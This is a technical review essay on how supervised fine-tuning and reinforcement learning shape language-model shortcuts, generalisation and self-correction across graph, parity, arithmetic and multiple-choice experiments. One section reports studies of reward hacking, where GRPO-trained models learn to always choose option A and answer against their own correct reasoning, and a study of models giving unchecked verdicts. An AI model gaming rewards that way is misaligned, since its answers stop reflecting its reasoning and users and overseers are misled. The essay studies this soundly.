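*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small task in which correct prefixes create a shortcut. The prompt lists the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths leave a central start node. It also gives a goal node at the end of one path, and the model has to write the nodes from start to goal.

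In a graph with two paths, S→4→9→2 and S→7→1→5, the correct answer for the goal 5 is S, 7, 1, 5. When the model sees "S, 7" during SFT, it can predict the next node by finding the one edge that leaves 7, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The cheat doesn't work for the first node after the start, because two edges leave S. To choose between 4 and 7, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, which is simple in itself, since only one edge leads into each node. But giving the model the correct prefix during training removes most of the signal for learning this, because once it has the "7", it can predict the "1" by looking up one edge. If it had to predict the "1" without the "7", it would need to trace the path backwards, which would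 also reveal the "7".

A model trained this way picks a path at random and then follows it without error. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) summarises results in which a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, all did no better than chance, even with only two paths. The test graphs were of the same kind as the training graphs, so a change of distribution can't explain the failure.

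In the star graph, the model never learns the deciding token. This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors adding up. A model with a 1% error rate per token makes at least one error in 200 tokens about 87% of the time, but it may still have learned the task, and a program that checks its steps could correct its errors. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the star-graph model must continue from its own mistake at test time, whereas in training it always continued from a correct prefix.

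As a remedy, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the model to predict several future tokens without showing it the correct ones in between. This worked in some settings, which supports their explanation, although *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that it did not work consistently.

An outcome reward has no obvious advantage on this task as it stands. Only one path is correct, so the policy gradient has the same direction as the SFT gradient, and a correct path that the model samples contains the same giveaway prefix. But if the model may write freely before its answer, it could write the path backwards from the goal, one easy step at a time, and then copy it out in reverse. A reward for the final path would reinforce that text, provided the model sometimes writes it unprompted.

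### Planning on a hidden graph

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse a task in which many answers are correct. Each question gives a source and a target node in a graph, and the model writes a path between them, one node per token. The graph is the same for every question and does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to store it in its parameters. The main graph has 100 nodes, with a 15% chance of an edge between any two.

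Wang and colleagues train on about 20% of the reachable pairs, with ten random paths for each, and test on the rest. Their model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They also use a graph from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. Each node in the graph is an arrangement of the blocks, and each edge is a legal move.

Their analysis assumes that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the target and the current node, and the attention patterns of their trained models support this. Under that assumption, they prove that SFT converges to the next-node frequencies in the training paths. If the training paths to node 50 go from node 7 to node 12 nine times and to node 30 once, the model learns to give those moves probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model therefore learns a separate label prior for each combination of target and current node.

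Copying these frequencies does no harm on combinations that the training data contains, because every training path is valid. For combinations that never occur, the theorem allows any output. A person could fill many of these gaps by inferring, for example, that 7 leads to 50 if one path shows that 7 leads to 12 and another shows that 12 leads to 50. That inference cannot be made from a table of frequencies alone. The SFT model was also weak on rare edges it had seen. Every legal Blocksworld move occurred at least once in training, but the model gave some of the infrequent ones low weights. The reinforcement-learning models captured the moves better.

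With a 0/1 reward, the policy gradient amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, as Wang and colleagues also prove for this task. Any advantage over SFT on the training paths must therefore come from new paths the model finds. When it searches for a route from node 7 to node 50, it may pass through nodes that no training path to 50 visited, and each successful route through them gives it an example of how to reach 50 from there.

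They then continued training copies of one SFT model. Test accuracy fell steadily with more SFT on the original paths and rose with the policy gradient. But the SFT copy was trained on the same ten paths per pair again, and the theorem implies that SFT on fresh correct paths would do as well as the policy gradient. In this experiment, the reward filtered new data. The theorems also treat each combination of target and current node as a separate table entry, so they explain how search fills more of the table but do not show that it teaches the model transitivity.

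### Why the policy gradient loses variety

Plain policy-gradient training reduces the probability of wrong paths on the training pairs to zero, then keeps narrowing the set of correct paths the model chooses. As in Geodesic's simulations, chance differences in sampling create a preference between equally good answers, and nothing corrects it. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, no update brings the model closer to an even spread over the valid next nodes.

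In their experiment, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of different correct paths in 100 samples fell until the model produced only one per pair. Test accuracy declined as the number of different paths fell.

The drift after 100% accuracy depends on using the plain form of the method. GRPO would stop updating at that point, because groups of answers that are all correct provide no training signal.

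The usual protection is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the one it started as. At a stable point, Wang and colleagues show, every next node that keeps any probability has

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{start}}(k)\, e^{\,p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{start}}(k)$ is its original probability, $p(k)$ the chance that a path through it turns out valid, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts with 1% on the only good node and 99% on a useless one. With $\lambda = 1$ the good node ends at about 2.7%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ at 99.6%. A strong penalty thus preserves variety, but it would preserve a habit of guessing too. In the experiments, raising $\lambda$ increased the variety of paths and lowered training accuracy.

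### Q-learning and rewards for single steps

Q-learning, an older reinforcement-learning method, treats the score of each next node as an estimate of future reward. It trains that score to equal the immediate reward plus the best score available one step later. When Q-learning used an outcome reward in Wang and colleagues' task, accuracy fell to near zero on both training and test pairs. The outcome reward doesn't penalise jumps between unconnected nodes, so high scores spread along edges that don't exist, until all next nodes other than the target have the same score.

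A process reward, which judges single steps, repaired this. The model received 1 for reaching the target and −1 for any step between unconnected nodes. Wang and colleagues prove that the score of a next node other than the target then converges to one of three values:

| Connected to the current node? | Can reach the target? | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
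| no | no | −1 |

All the good next nodes end with the same score, so the model's answers stay varied. The proof requires every combination of target, current node and next node to keep appearing in training, but these can come from an older model's answers.

Q-learning with the process reward reached about the same training accuracy as the policy gradient and clearly higher test accuracy. However, the comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward. The process reward reveals which edges exist, whereas the policy gradient's reward depended only on whether the whole path was correct.

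### Parity, where each step needs its own feedback

The policy gradient could work with outcome rewards in the planning task because the SFT model already found many correct paths. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, study tasks where that is much harder. Their main example is parity, where the input is a row of random bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ bits that the model has to identify.

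In a parity problem, the two answers are equally common, and someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. For the same reason, when a model is trained on questions and final answers alone, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter.

A chain of reasoning breaks the task into multiplications of two bits. If the relevant bits are −1, +1, −1 and −1, the first step multiplies them in pairs to give −1 and +1, and the second multiplies those results to give −1. Eight relevant bits take three steps. The network is a one-layer transformer that rereads its own output at each step. Lyu and colleagues build in a suitable function for combining two bits and a mask that limits each step to the previous step's results, so the network only has to learn which positions to look at.

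Suppose the model gets the first step wrong and writes +1, +1. The second step of the correct chain is still −1, although the product of what the model wrote is +1. SFT without teacher forcing trains the second step towards −1, which doesn't help until the first step is right, so the model learns one step of the chain per update. Lyu and colleagues' process reward compares the second step with +1, the right continuation of what the model wrote. Every step has a useful target from the start, so the model learns the whole chain in a single update.

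| Training method | Earlier steps come from | Each step is judged against | Result on parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with teacher forcing | the given answer | the given next step | all steps at once |
| SFT without teacher forcing | the model | the given next step | one step after another |
| Policy gradient, process reward | the model | the right continuation of the model's own text | all steps at once |
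| Policy gradient, outcome reward | the model | nothing until the final answer | almost no useful gradient |

Ordinary SFT uses teacher forcing, so on parity it learns as fast as the policy gradient with a process reward, while the policy gradient with an outcome reward makes almost no progress. Lyu and colleagues conclude that comparisons should account for feedback on intermediate steps instead of attributing every difference to reinforcement learning or SFT.

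Teacher forcing helps with parity because the given steps divide a hard computation into easy ones. It hurts in the star graph because predicting the first node requires the whole computation, and once that node is given, the model can predict the later ones without doing that computation.

The proofs also cover $k$-AND, a function with a very lopsided label prior. Its answer is +1 only if all $k$ relevant bits are +1, so with eight random bits, always answering −1 is right 255 times out of 256. The first step of the chain combines the bits in pairs, and a quarter of the results are +1. Written-out steps can thus give a model much more balanced examples than the final answers do.

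### Learning when to revise an answer

A long answer can also include a decision to discard an attempt and start again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that reinforcement learning trains this decision and SFT doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on a three-digit number times a longer one. One version learned by SFT from worked solutions that could include errors and corrections, and another by GRPO with a reward for the correct product. The accuracies come from 100 questions per size:

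| Digits | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with corrections | 94% | 49% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| GRPO | 92% | 90% | 72% | 53% | 34% |

To separate skill at multiplying from judgment, Zhao and colleagues estimate how often a single attempt is right ($s$) and how often the model tries again after a wrong one ($w$). Both models nearly always keep a correct answer, in which case

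$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,w}$$

A model that is right on 20% of attempts and retries half of its errors reaches 33% accuracy. The share of wrong answers that the GRPO model retried, $w$, stayed between 40% and 60% even on large numbers. The SFT model's $w$ fell towards zero, so it accepted its first answer whether it was right or wrong, much as a collapsed guesser outputs "yes" for every parcel.

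Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that better decisions are the main reason the GRPO model generalises better. Their own formula suggests that revision helps, but that most of the gap was there at the first attempt. On 3×7, an accuracy of 72% with $w$ at 50% implies that about 56% of the GRPO model's single attempts were right. The SFT model, which hardly ever retried, was right about 4% of the time, and giving it the GRPO model's $w$ would raise that only to about 8%.

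The theoretical explanation concerns how the training signal is divided between attempts and decisions. An outcome reward multiplies every token's gradient by the same advantage, so both attempts and decisions receive the signal. A KL penalty adds up over tokens, so it restrains an attempt of several hundred tokens far more than a one-token decision. Zhao and colleagues argue that SFT resembles a KL penalty with no reward to counter it, and so fails to train the decision.

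But SFT also gives every token the same weight, 1, as the paper's appendix states. The paper finds an imbalance by rewriting the SFT gradient so that each token has a weight of one over its probability, but the same rewriting would apply to the policy gradient. An attempt also contributes hundreds of terms to the gradient under either method. The GRPO training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and the SFT training had none.

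A simpler explanation is that GRPO trained the model on its own mistakes, while SFT trained it on prepared ones. Zhao and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who blamed this mismatch for SFT's failure to teach self-correction. GRPO also makes the model less likely to stop at a wrong answer, because such an attempt gets a negative advantage, and SFT has no such penalty. GRPO also used more data. It sampled eight answers per question over two passes, giving up to 320,000 answers for 20,000 questions, while SFT trained on 20,000 prepared solutions four times each.

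Some evidence beyond this experiment also suggests that SFT has trouble teaching revision. Zhao and colleagues quote results from Kang and colleagues (2025), who varied the share of wrong-to-right corrections in SFT data from 0% to 100%. After training, two models made corrections between 3.6% and 5.8% of the time, with no clear trend. This is evidence against the idea that SFT models keep their first answers merely because revisions are rare in the data.

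### What reward cannot find

An outcome reward can strengthen only what the model samples, and in a long answer the correct chain of steps may be very rare. If each of five steps comes out right 60% of the time, the whole chain is right about 8% of the time. At 10% per step, it is right once in 100,000 tries. Teacher forcing avoids this multiplication because it can train the model on the fifth step before the model reliably gets the first one right.

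Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out the cost for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each question has exactly one correct response. If the starting model gives that response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of the policy gradient can bring the error on such questions down to $\varepsilon$ after a number of reward checks of roughly

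$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the others. The cost is manageable when $\alpha$ is 1%. But if the model is only guessing among $k$ possible tokens at each of $N$ positions, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$. With ten tokens and ten positions, $1/\alpha$ is ten billion.

The error over all questions depends on how many of them the starting model has practically no chance of answering. Suppose the model gives the correct response at least 1% of the time on 90% of the questions, and is no better than random on the rest. Training with reward can then bring the overall error down to a little over 10% with a reasonable number of checks, but going below 10% can take exponentially many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, this limit applies to any method that has only the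 starting model and an outcome reward, including any improved policy gradient.

If the verifier gives a process reward after every token, the model can find the correct tokens one at a time. In the worst case, the search term grows roughly with $N \times k$ instead of $k^N$, or 100 instead of ten billion in the example. In the paper's simulations, when the starting model had almost no chance of answering a question correctly, a process reward raised that chance but an outcome reward did not.

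They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on a set of mathematics problems. The post-trained model gave correct answers more often on most problems, but both models had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones. Because these estimates come from a limited number of samples, they can't show whether a model never succeeds or succeeds very rarely. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning extends what the base model can do or mostly makes its existing answers more likely.

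The assumption of a single correct response fits a yes/no question badly, because any text that ends in the right word earns the reward. A model that guesses "yes" is rewarded on 70% of the parcels, whatever it writes beforehand, so rewarded answers are common. Sound comparisons of the two numbers may still be rare. If the model writes one only once in 100,000 tries, an outcome reward will almost never reinforce comparing over guessing. The model would first need examples of the comparison to copy, or a reward for the separate steps.

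## Experiments with a shortcut planted in the training data

Nobody knows all the shortcuts a model could use in ordinary training data. Some researchers therefore plant one in the data, at a strength they choose, and then test the model on questions where the shortcut no longer works.

### Which feature a rewarded model relies on

In an early experiment of this kind, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used the policy-gradient method PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*). Positive text earned more reward if the prompt contained a target feature, and negative text earned more if it didn't. A second, spurious feature usually accompanied the target. In one task, every prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review"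 after the rating.

The training prompts contained both features, neither, or only the spurious one. The share of training prompts with only the spurious feature measures how much evidence the data contain against the shortcut. The test also included prompts with only the target feature, and training had no prompts of this kind.

Cruz and colleagues measured how easily the pretrained model could detect each feature by training a classifier to recognise it and calculating how many bits it would take to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. Fewer bits mean an easier feature. When the training data contained no counterexamples to the shortcut, the model relied more on the target feature in tasks where that feature was relatively easy to detect. Harder targets needed more counterexamples. To get a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, the model needed 1% counterexamples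 in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the task with the hardest target.

The 50% case may not be a success. With that many counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts contain the target feature, so negative text is correct for the rest. The reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply in this task, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model would earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature without having learned the target feature. If their explanation is right, this is majority collapse under a policy gradient, with a label prior of 75%.

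Lovering and colleagues found the same two patterns with SFT in 2021, though with much smaller errors when counterexamples were common. Their task was classification, so the smaller errors could come from the task as well as from the training method. Still, rewarding a model's own answers did not remove its preference for features that were already easy to detect.

### When the correct answer is always option A

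The most direct test of an answer-position prior is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). They turned school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset into questions with four options, and used GRPO to train ten models on 1,266 of them. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The correct option was always A in one version of the training data, while the other version had the same options in shuffled order. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

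When the training data always placed the correct answer at A, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of "A" answers rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached about 67% accuracy after training on shuffled options. After training on data where A was always correct, it chose A 99% of the time and its accuracy was only 26%. Random guessing would score 25%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy.

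Every reward in this experiment was correct, but the rewards still favoured the shortcut. A model that works out the answers and gets 82% right receives an average reward of 0.82, while one that always answers "A" receives 1. The wrong answers are always B, C or D, so correcting them pushes the model towards A. A model that makes few mistakes gets little of this push, which may be why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that a similar comparison, between a certain reward and an uncertain one, largely predicts when GRPO makes a model give a verdict that nobody checks.

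The training schedule may also have contributed to the shortcut. In the first stage, the models had to give a letter without writing any reasoning, which makes multi-step problems much harder to solve. They wrote reasoning before answering only in the third stage, and by then some may already have learned to choose A.

Many models then still solved the problems but did not use their solutions to choose an answer. In one example, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. To measure how often correct reasoning preceded a wrong choice, Mishra and colleagues used a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer and, separately, a language model as a judge.

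| Model | Shuffled options: program | Shuffled options: judge | Always A: program | Always A: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 11% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 6% | 19% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 2% | 16% | 29% |

The two measures give different rates for the problem, but both rise steeply in three of these four models. The judge probably overcounts for weak models. For Gemma 3 1B after training on shuffled options, the judge's rate was 31%, compared with 6% from the program.

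The tendency to choose A also carried over to other questions. On 50 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time after "always A" training, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Another prompt offered a choice between two careers, killing people for money or honest work. The same model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B, which shows that it chose by position rather than content. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

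This experiment shows that a policy gradient can teach a label-prior shortcut to a model that can solve the task. Mishra and colleagues trained no SFT models, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT would do better. A model that gives "A" all its probability would have an SFT loss of zero on these labels, so SFT would not have penalized the shortcut either.

### Comparisons with SFT

No study described here trains the same model once with SFT and once with an on-policy policy gradient on the same skewed labels, then tests both versions on changed label frequencies, though two come close in different ways.

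*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two forms of preference training, DPO and KTO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. Neither is a policy-gradient method, because both learn from a fixed set of answers. The experiment used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and nine datasets, in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a planted pattern.

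Two of the patterns resemble label priors. In a task with questions about documents, the preferred answers that carried the pattern were all "no answer". In a mathematics task, they were all between 1 and 5. Raising the "no answer" pattern from 10% to 90% caused a large drop in accuracy, and Shuieh and colleagues mention no exception among the three methods. In the mathematics task, DPO and KTO scored higher than SFT at both levels. But the higher level slightly lowered their accuracy and in some cases raised SFT's, so their lead isn't clear evidence that they resist the shortcut better.

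On the other document tasks, SFT did better, scoring roughly 0.40 to 0.48 against 0.30 to 0.34 for preference training. The planted pattern in these tasks was a word or date that appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one. Preference training compares the two kinds of answer, and the planted word or date distinguishes them perfectly. SFT trains only on the preferred answers, so the model learns the rest of the answer along with the planted pattern. Shuieh and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The result suggests that training on wrong answers may not always help against shortcuts.

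The largest claimed advantage over SFT is in Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B on eight tasks with two possible labels, and reported that their variant of PPO improved accuracy by 40 to 60 percentage points. These are the Qwen results on four of the tasks:

| Training | BoolQ | FEVER | IMDB | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.15% | 50.25% | 54.97% | 50.50% |
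| SFT, 20 epochs | 48.76% | 49.68% | 55.38% | 47.50% |
| Plain PPO | 37.71% | 39.97% | 51.14% | 84.50% |
| BinaryPPO without entropy bonus | 12.46% | 30.77% | 7.74% | 55.00% |
| BinaryPPO, 10 epochs | 97.35% | 95.57% | 98.26% | 98.00% |

The BoolQ result suggests that the SFT models had not collapsed to one label. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's training set are "yes", so a constant answer would score about 62% or 38%, but Qwen scored 49% after SFT. On evenly split datasets such as IMDB, accuracy can't distinguish a constant answer from random guessing.

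The bigger problem is that the SFT models hardly changed. Twenty passes over JailbreakBench, which has only 200 prompts, should be enough to memorise many of the labels, yet the model scored slightly worse than before training. The best model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ alone in 2019 reached 69.6%. The SFT runs in *BinaryPPO* therefore probably had a fault, and a gain over them is weak evidence about SFT in general.

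Plain PPO seems to have collapsed to giving the same answer to every question. Its score of 37.71% on BoolQ is almost exactly the share of "no" answers, and Qwen and Gemma both scored 39.97% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Two different models are unlikely to get identical scores unless both always give the same answer. Oddly, they seem to have collapsed to the rarer label, although a reward for correct answers should favour the more common one.

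The reward formula may explain this. Pandey and Jin define the reward for answer $a$ to question $x$ with correct label $y$ as

$$r(x,a,y) = \kappa \; s(a,y)\, \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid x)$$

where $s$ is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, $\kappa$ sets the scale, and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave the answer when sampling it. The logarithm of a probability is negative. With a positive $\kappa$, the formula therefore gives correct answers a negative reward and wrong answers a positive one. With a negative $\kappa$ the signs are right, but a correct answer earns less the more confident the model is, which contradicts the stated aim of rewarding confidence.

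The results without the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied answers, also suggest there may be a sign error. Always giving one label on IMDB would score 50%, but the model trained without the bonus scored 7.74%. It either mostly produced something other than the two labels or had learned to tell the reviews apart and gave the opposite answer. The sign error is a guess, since the code may differ from the formula.

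Even a corrected version wouldn't isolate the effect of reward, because BinaryPPO's loss also contains a supervised term for the correct label. The paper calls the method offline because the questions and labels come from a fixed dataset, but the model samples its own answers during training, as in GRPO.

It is also unclear whether the high scores were measured on new questions. All the JailbreakBench scores are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if the test used the full set of 200 prompts. When Pandey and Jin tested their Qwen model on a rebuilt validation set for CLadder, a causal-reasoning task, it scored 50.00%, down from 95–97% in the main experiment. Gemma still scored 87.46%.

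One variant in the paper is relevant to label priors. With equal sampling of the data but without the BinaryPPO objective, Qwen scored 91.99% on BoolQ and 92.06% on FEVER, compared with below 40% on both for plain PPO. The paper's heading and text describe this variant differently, so it is unclear exactly what changed. If the text is right, balancing the labels was enough to prevent plain PPO's collapse on these two datasets.

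### Repairing a model that has learned the wrong thing

A policy gradient might still help remove a shortcut that a model has already learned. Mishra and colleagues tested this by giving their "always A" models another 200 GRPO steps on shuffled options. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate at which the judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice fell from 66% to under 1%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell only from 43% to 25%, and in two of the three training runs that model still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

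Slow recovery is expected after near-total collapse, because a group of samples then rarely contains the right letter. SFT doesn't depend on sampling the right letter, but the experiment didn't include SFT on the shuffled options.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used SFT to damage a model's reasoning and GRPO to repair it. They started from the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B and corrupted the worked solutions in GSM8K. In some solutions, a program changed a number or an operation and carried the error through to the end. In others, only the reasoning or only the final answer was wrong. They varied the type and place of the error and the share of corrupted solutions, which gave 361 versions of the training data, including the clean one. They counted a question as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

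The SFT model trained on clean solutions solved 43.61% of the test questions. When all the solutions were corrupted, the average fell to 13.80%, and the worst version scored near zero. GRPO on the original questions, with a reward based on the correct answers, then raised the models to about 60%. No version finished more than 1.83 points below the one that started from clean solutions.

Corrupting only the final answer did the most damage under SFT. The model learned to reason correctly and then write down a different number, much like the models that solved the problem and chose A. Training with the outcome reward made the model's answers match its reasoning again, whereas in the "always A" experiment it had made them stop matching. The effects differed because the model could get the answer without using the question only in the "always A" dataset.

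Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found damage that PPO could not repair. Their puzzles included Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Arc 1D (finding the rule that transforms a row of numbers) and Sudoku. SFT on the model's own incorrect solutions did little harm. In six of the seven tasks that allowed a comparison, later reinforcement learning had similar effects whether the SFT solutions were correct or incorrect. Sudoku was left out because the model produced no correct solutions to train on.

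They then shuffled their best SFT data so that each question came with the reasoning and answer for another question. After SFT on these pairs, PPO on Countdown and Arc 1D gained only a negligible reward in the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. Without the shuffling, Qwen2.5-3B had reached 69.7% on Countdown and 90.1% on Arc 1D with the same procedure.

| | Corrupted solutions | Shuffled pairs |
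|---|---|---|
| What SFT taught | wrong steps or answers for the right question | well-formed solutions to other questions |
| Ability before SFT | 22% of problems on one attempt | 0.4% on Countdown, 1.8% on Arc 1D, 0% on Sudoku |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, 40,000 steps | PPO, stalled after 60 to 80 updates |
| Result | full recovery | almost no recovery |

The most important difference is probably whether the training text still depended on the question. A corrupted GSM8K solution uses most of the question's numbers and usually contains only one wrong step, with the later steps following consistently from it. In shuffled data, the answer is unrelated to the question, so the best SFT can learn for a new question is the label prior. Cai and colleagues concluded from the model's outputs that the model had also memorised false pairs of questions and solutions.

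The original model's ability matters too. OLMo could already solve some of the problems, so GRPO could strengthen that ability once it found a few correct answers. Even the worst SFT version, which almost never gave a correct final answer, may have kept most of its arithmetic ability. Qwen could solve almost none of the puzzles and depended on SFT to learn how. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because reinforcement learning without any SFT improved the original Qwen model on most of the eight tasks. Shuffled SFT seems to have made Qwen harder to train.

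The two studies also differ in model, task, algorithm and length of training. Shuffling the GSM8K pairs for OLMo and then applying the same GRPO would show how much of the difference in results comes from breaking the link to the question.

Misra and colleagues argue that SFT teaches mainly the form of an answer and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. Their strongest evidence comes from SFT on just eight additions, all with wrong sums. GRPO reached 69.30% after SFT on this set, 60.71% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions, and 35.00% with no SFT. However, their scoring accepted only answers in an exact format, so part of the gain over no SFT may come from formatting. With 32 attempts per question, the model without SFT already solved 80.1%, so it could solve many problems that it usually failed in a single attempt.

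### Reducing a shortcut without reinforcement learning

Matton and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and change the questions. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, makes one copy of the question for each value of the shortcut feature. It then averages the model's predictions over the copies:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is question $x$ edited so that the shortcut has value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability of the positive label, and the weights $w_s(x)$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or they can be based on the probability the model assigns to each edited text. A procedure that needs no labels chooses between these two options.

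Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models with SFT on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut was an opinion at the end of the question, which said that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that the writer was unsure. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut accompanied 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this correlation. By Matton and colleagues' formula, a shortcut this strong shifts the log-odds by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, while a 70/30 label prior shifts them by only 0.85.

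They measured AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the six models, with the SFT loss applied only to the label:

| Method | Judging mathematics | Attorney or paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| Biased SFT | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Biased SFT, averaging over edited questions | 0.676 | 0.945 |
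| SFT on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

A score of 0.077 means the model almost always followed the opinion, which was now wrong. But the same model could judge solutions fairly well once averaging cancelled the opinion's effect. SFT on biased data had therefore added a strong shortcut without removing the model's ability to use the content. SFT on balanced data did as well as reinforcement learning or better in this comparison, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary to avoid the shortcut.

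Averaging works only if someone knows the shortcut and can edit it. This is easy for an answer-position prior, since one can average over different orders of the options. The label prior isn't part of the question's text, so there is nothing to edit, but one can subtract its contribution from the model's log-odds. This moves the point where the model switches from "no" to "yes", which helps with close cases. But if the model ignores the question, all parcels have the same score, and the correction shifts them equally.

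## Experiments that change the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning, changes the rules of a task after training, not its label frequencies. Its title became a popular summary of how the two methods differ. Later studies repeated parts of the experiment and traced much of the difference to the training data and to how long SFT runs.

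### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the changed-rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt always includes the rule.

In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real city streets. It trains with compass commands such as "north" and "southeast" and is tested with relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with pictures.

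Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT. From this shared starting point, they continued one copy with more SFT and another with the policy-gradient method PPO, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
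| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four. The navigation scores count single moves. With pictures, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes under the new commands.

Results were similar when the appearance of the task changed. After training on black cards, PPO raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. In the navigation task, the model was trained on routes in New York and tested on only 18 routes in other cities. It completed 3 of them (16.7%) at the start, 14 (77.8%) after PPO and 2 (11.1%) after SFT.

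During PPO training, the model could try each hand up to five times, with a message from the verifier after each wrong attempt, whereas each SFT example contained a single correct answer. The test also allowed several attempts and counted a hand as solved if any of them was right. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, PPO gained 0.48 points under the new card rule, compared with 2.99 points for five attempts and 5.99 for ten. Much of the gain in the card game therefore seems to come from practice at revising answers.

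Chu and colleagues tried to rule this out by running SFT on examples that included earlier errors and the verifier's messages. The score under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT causes memorisation whatever the data.

The rewards also carried more information than a plain 0 or 1. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points, and a wrong one lost between 1 and 3 points depending on the kind of mistake. In the navigation task, the model received a process reward, given after every move.

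### Instructions that never change

In the training data for the card game, the sentence about face cards is the same in every prompt. Neither SFT nor PPO penalizes a model that ignores it and always treats a king as 10, so neither taught the model to read the rule. The model could already follow instructions to some extent before this training, and the experiment mostly measures how much of that ability remained afterward.

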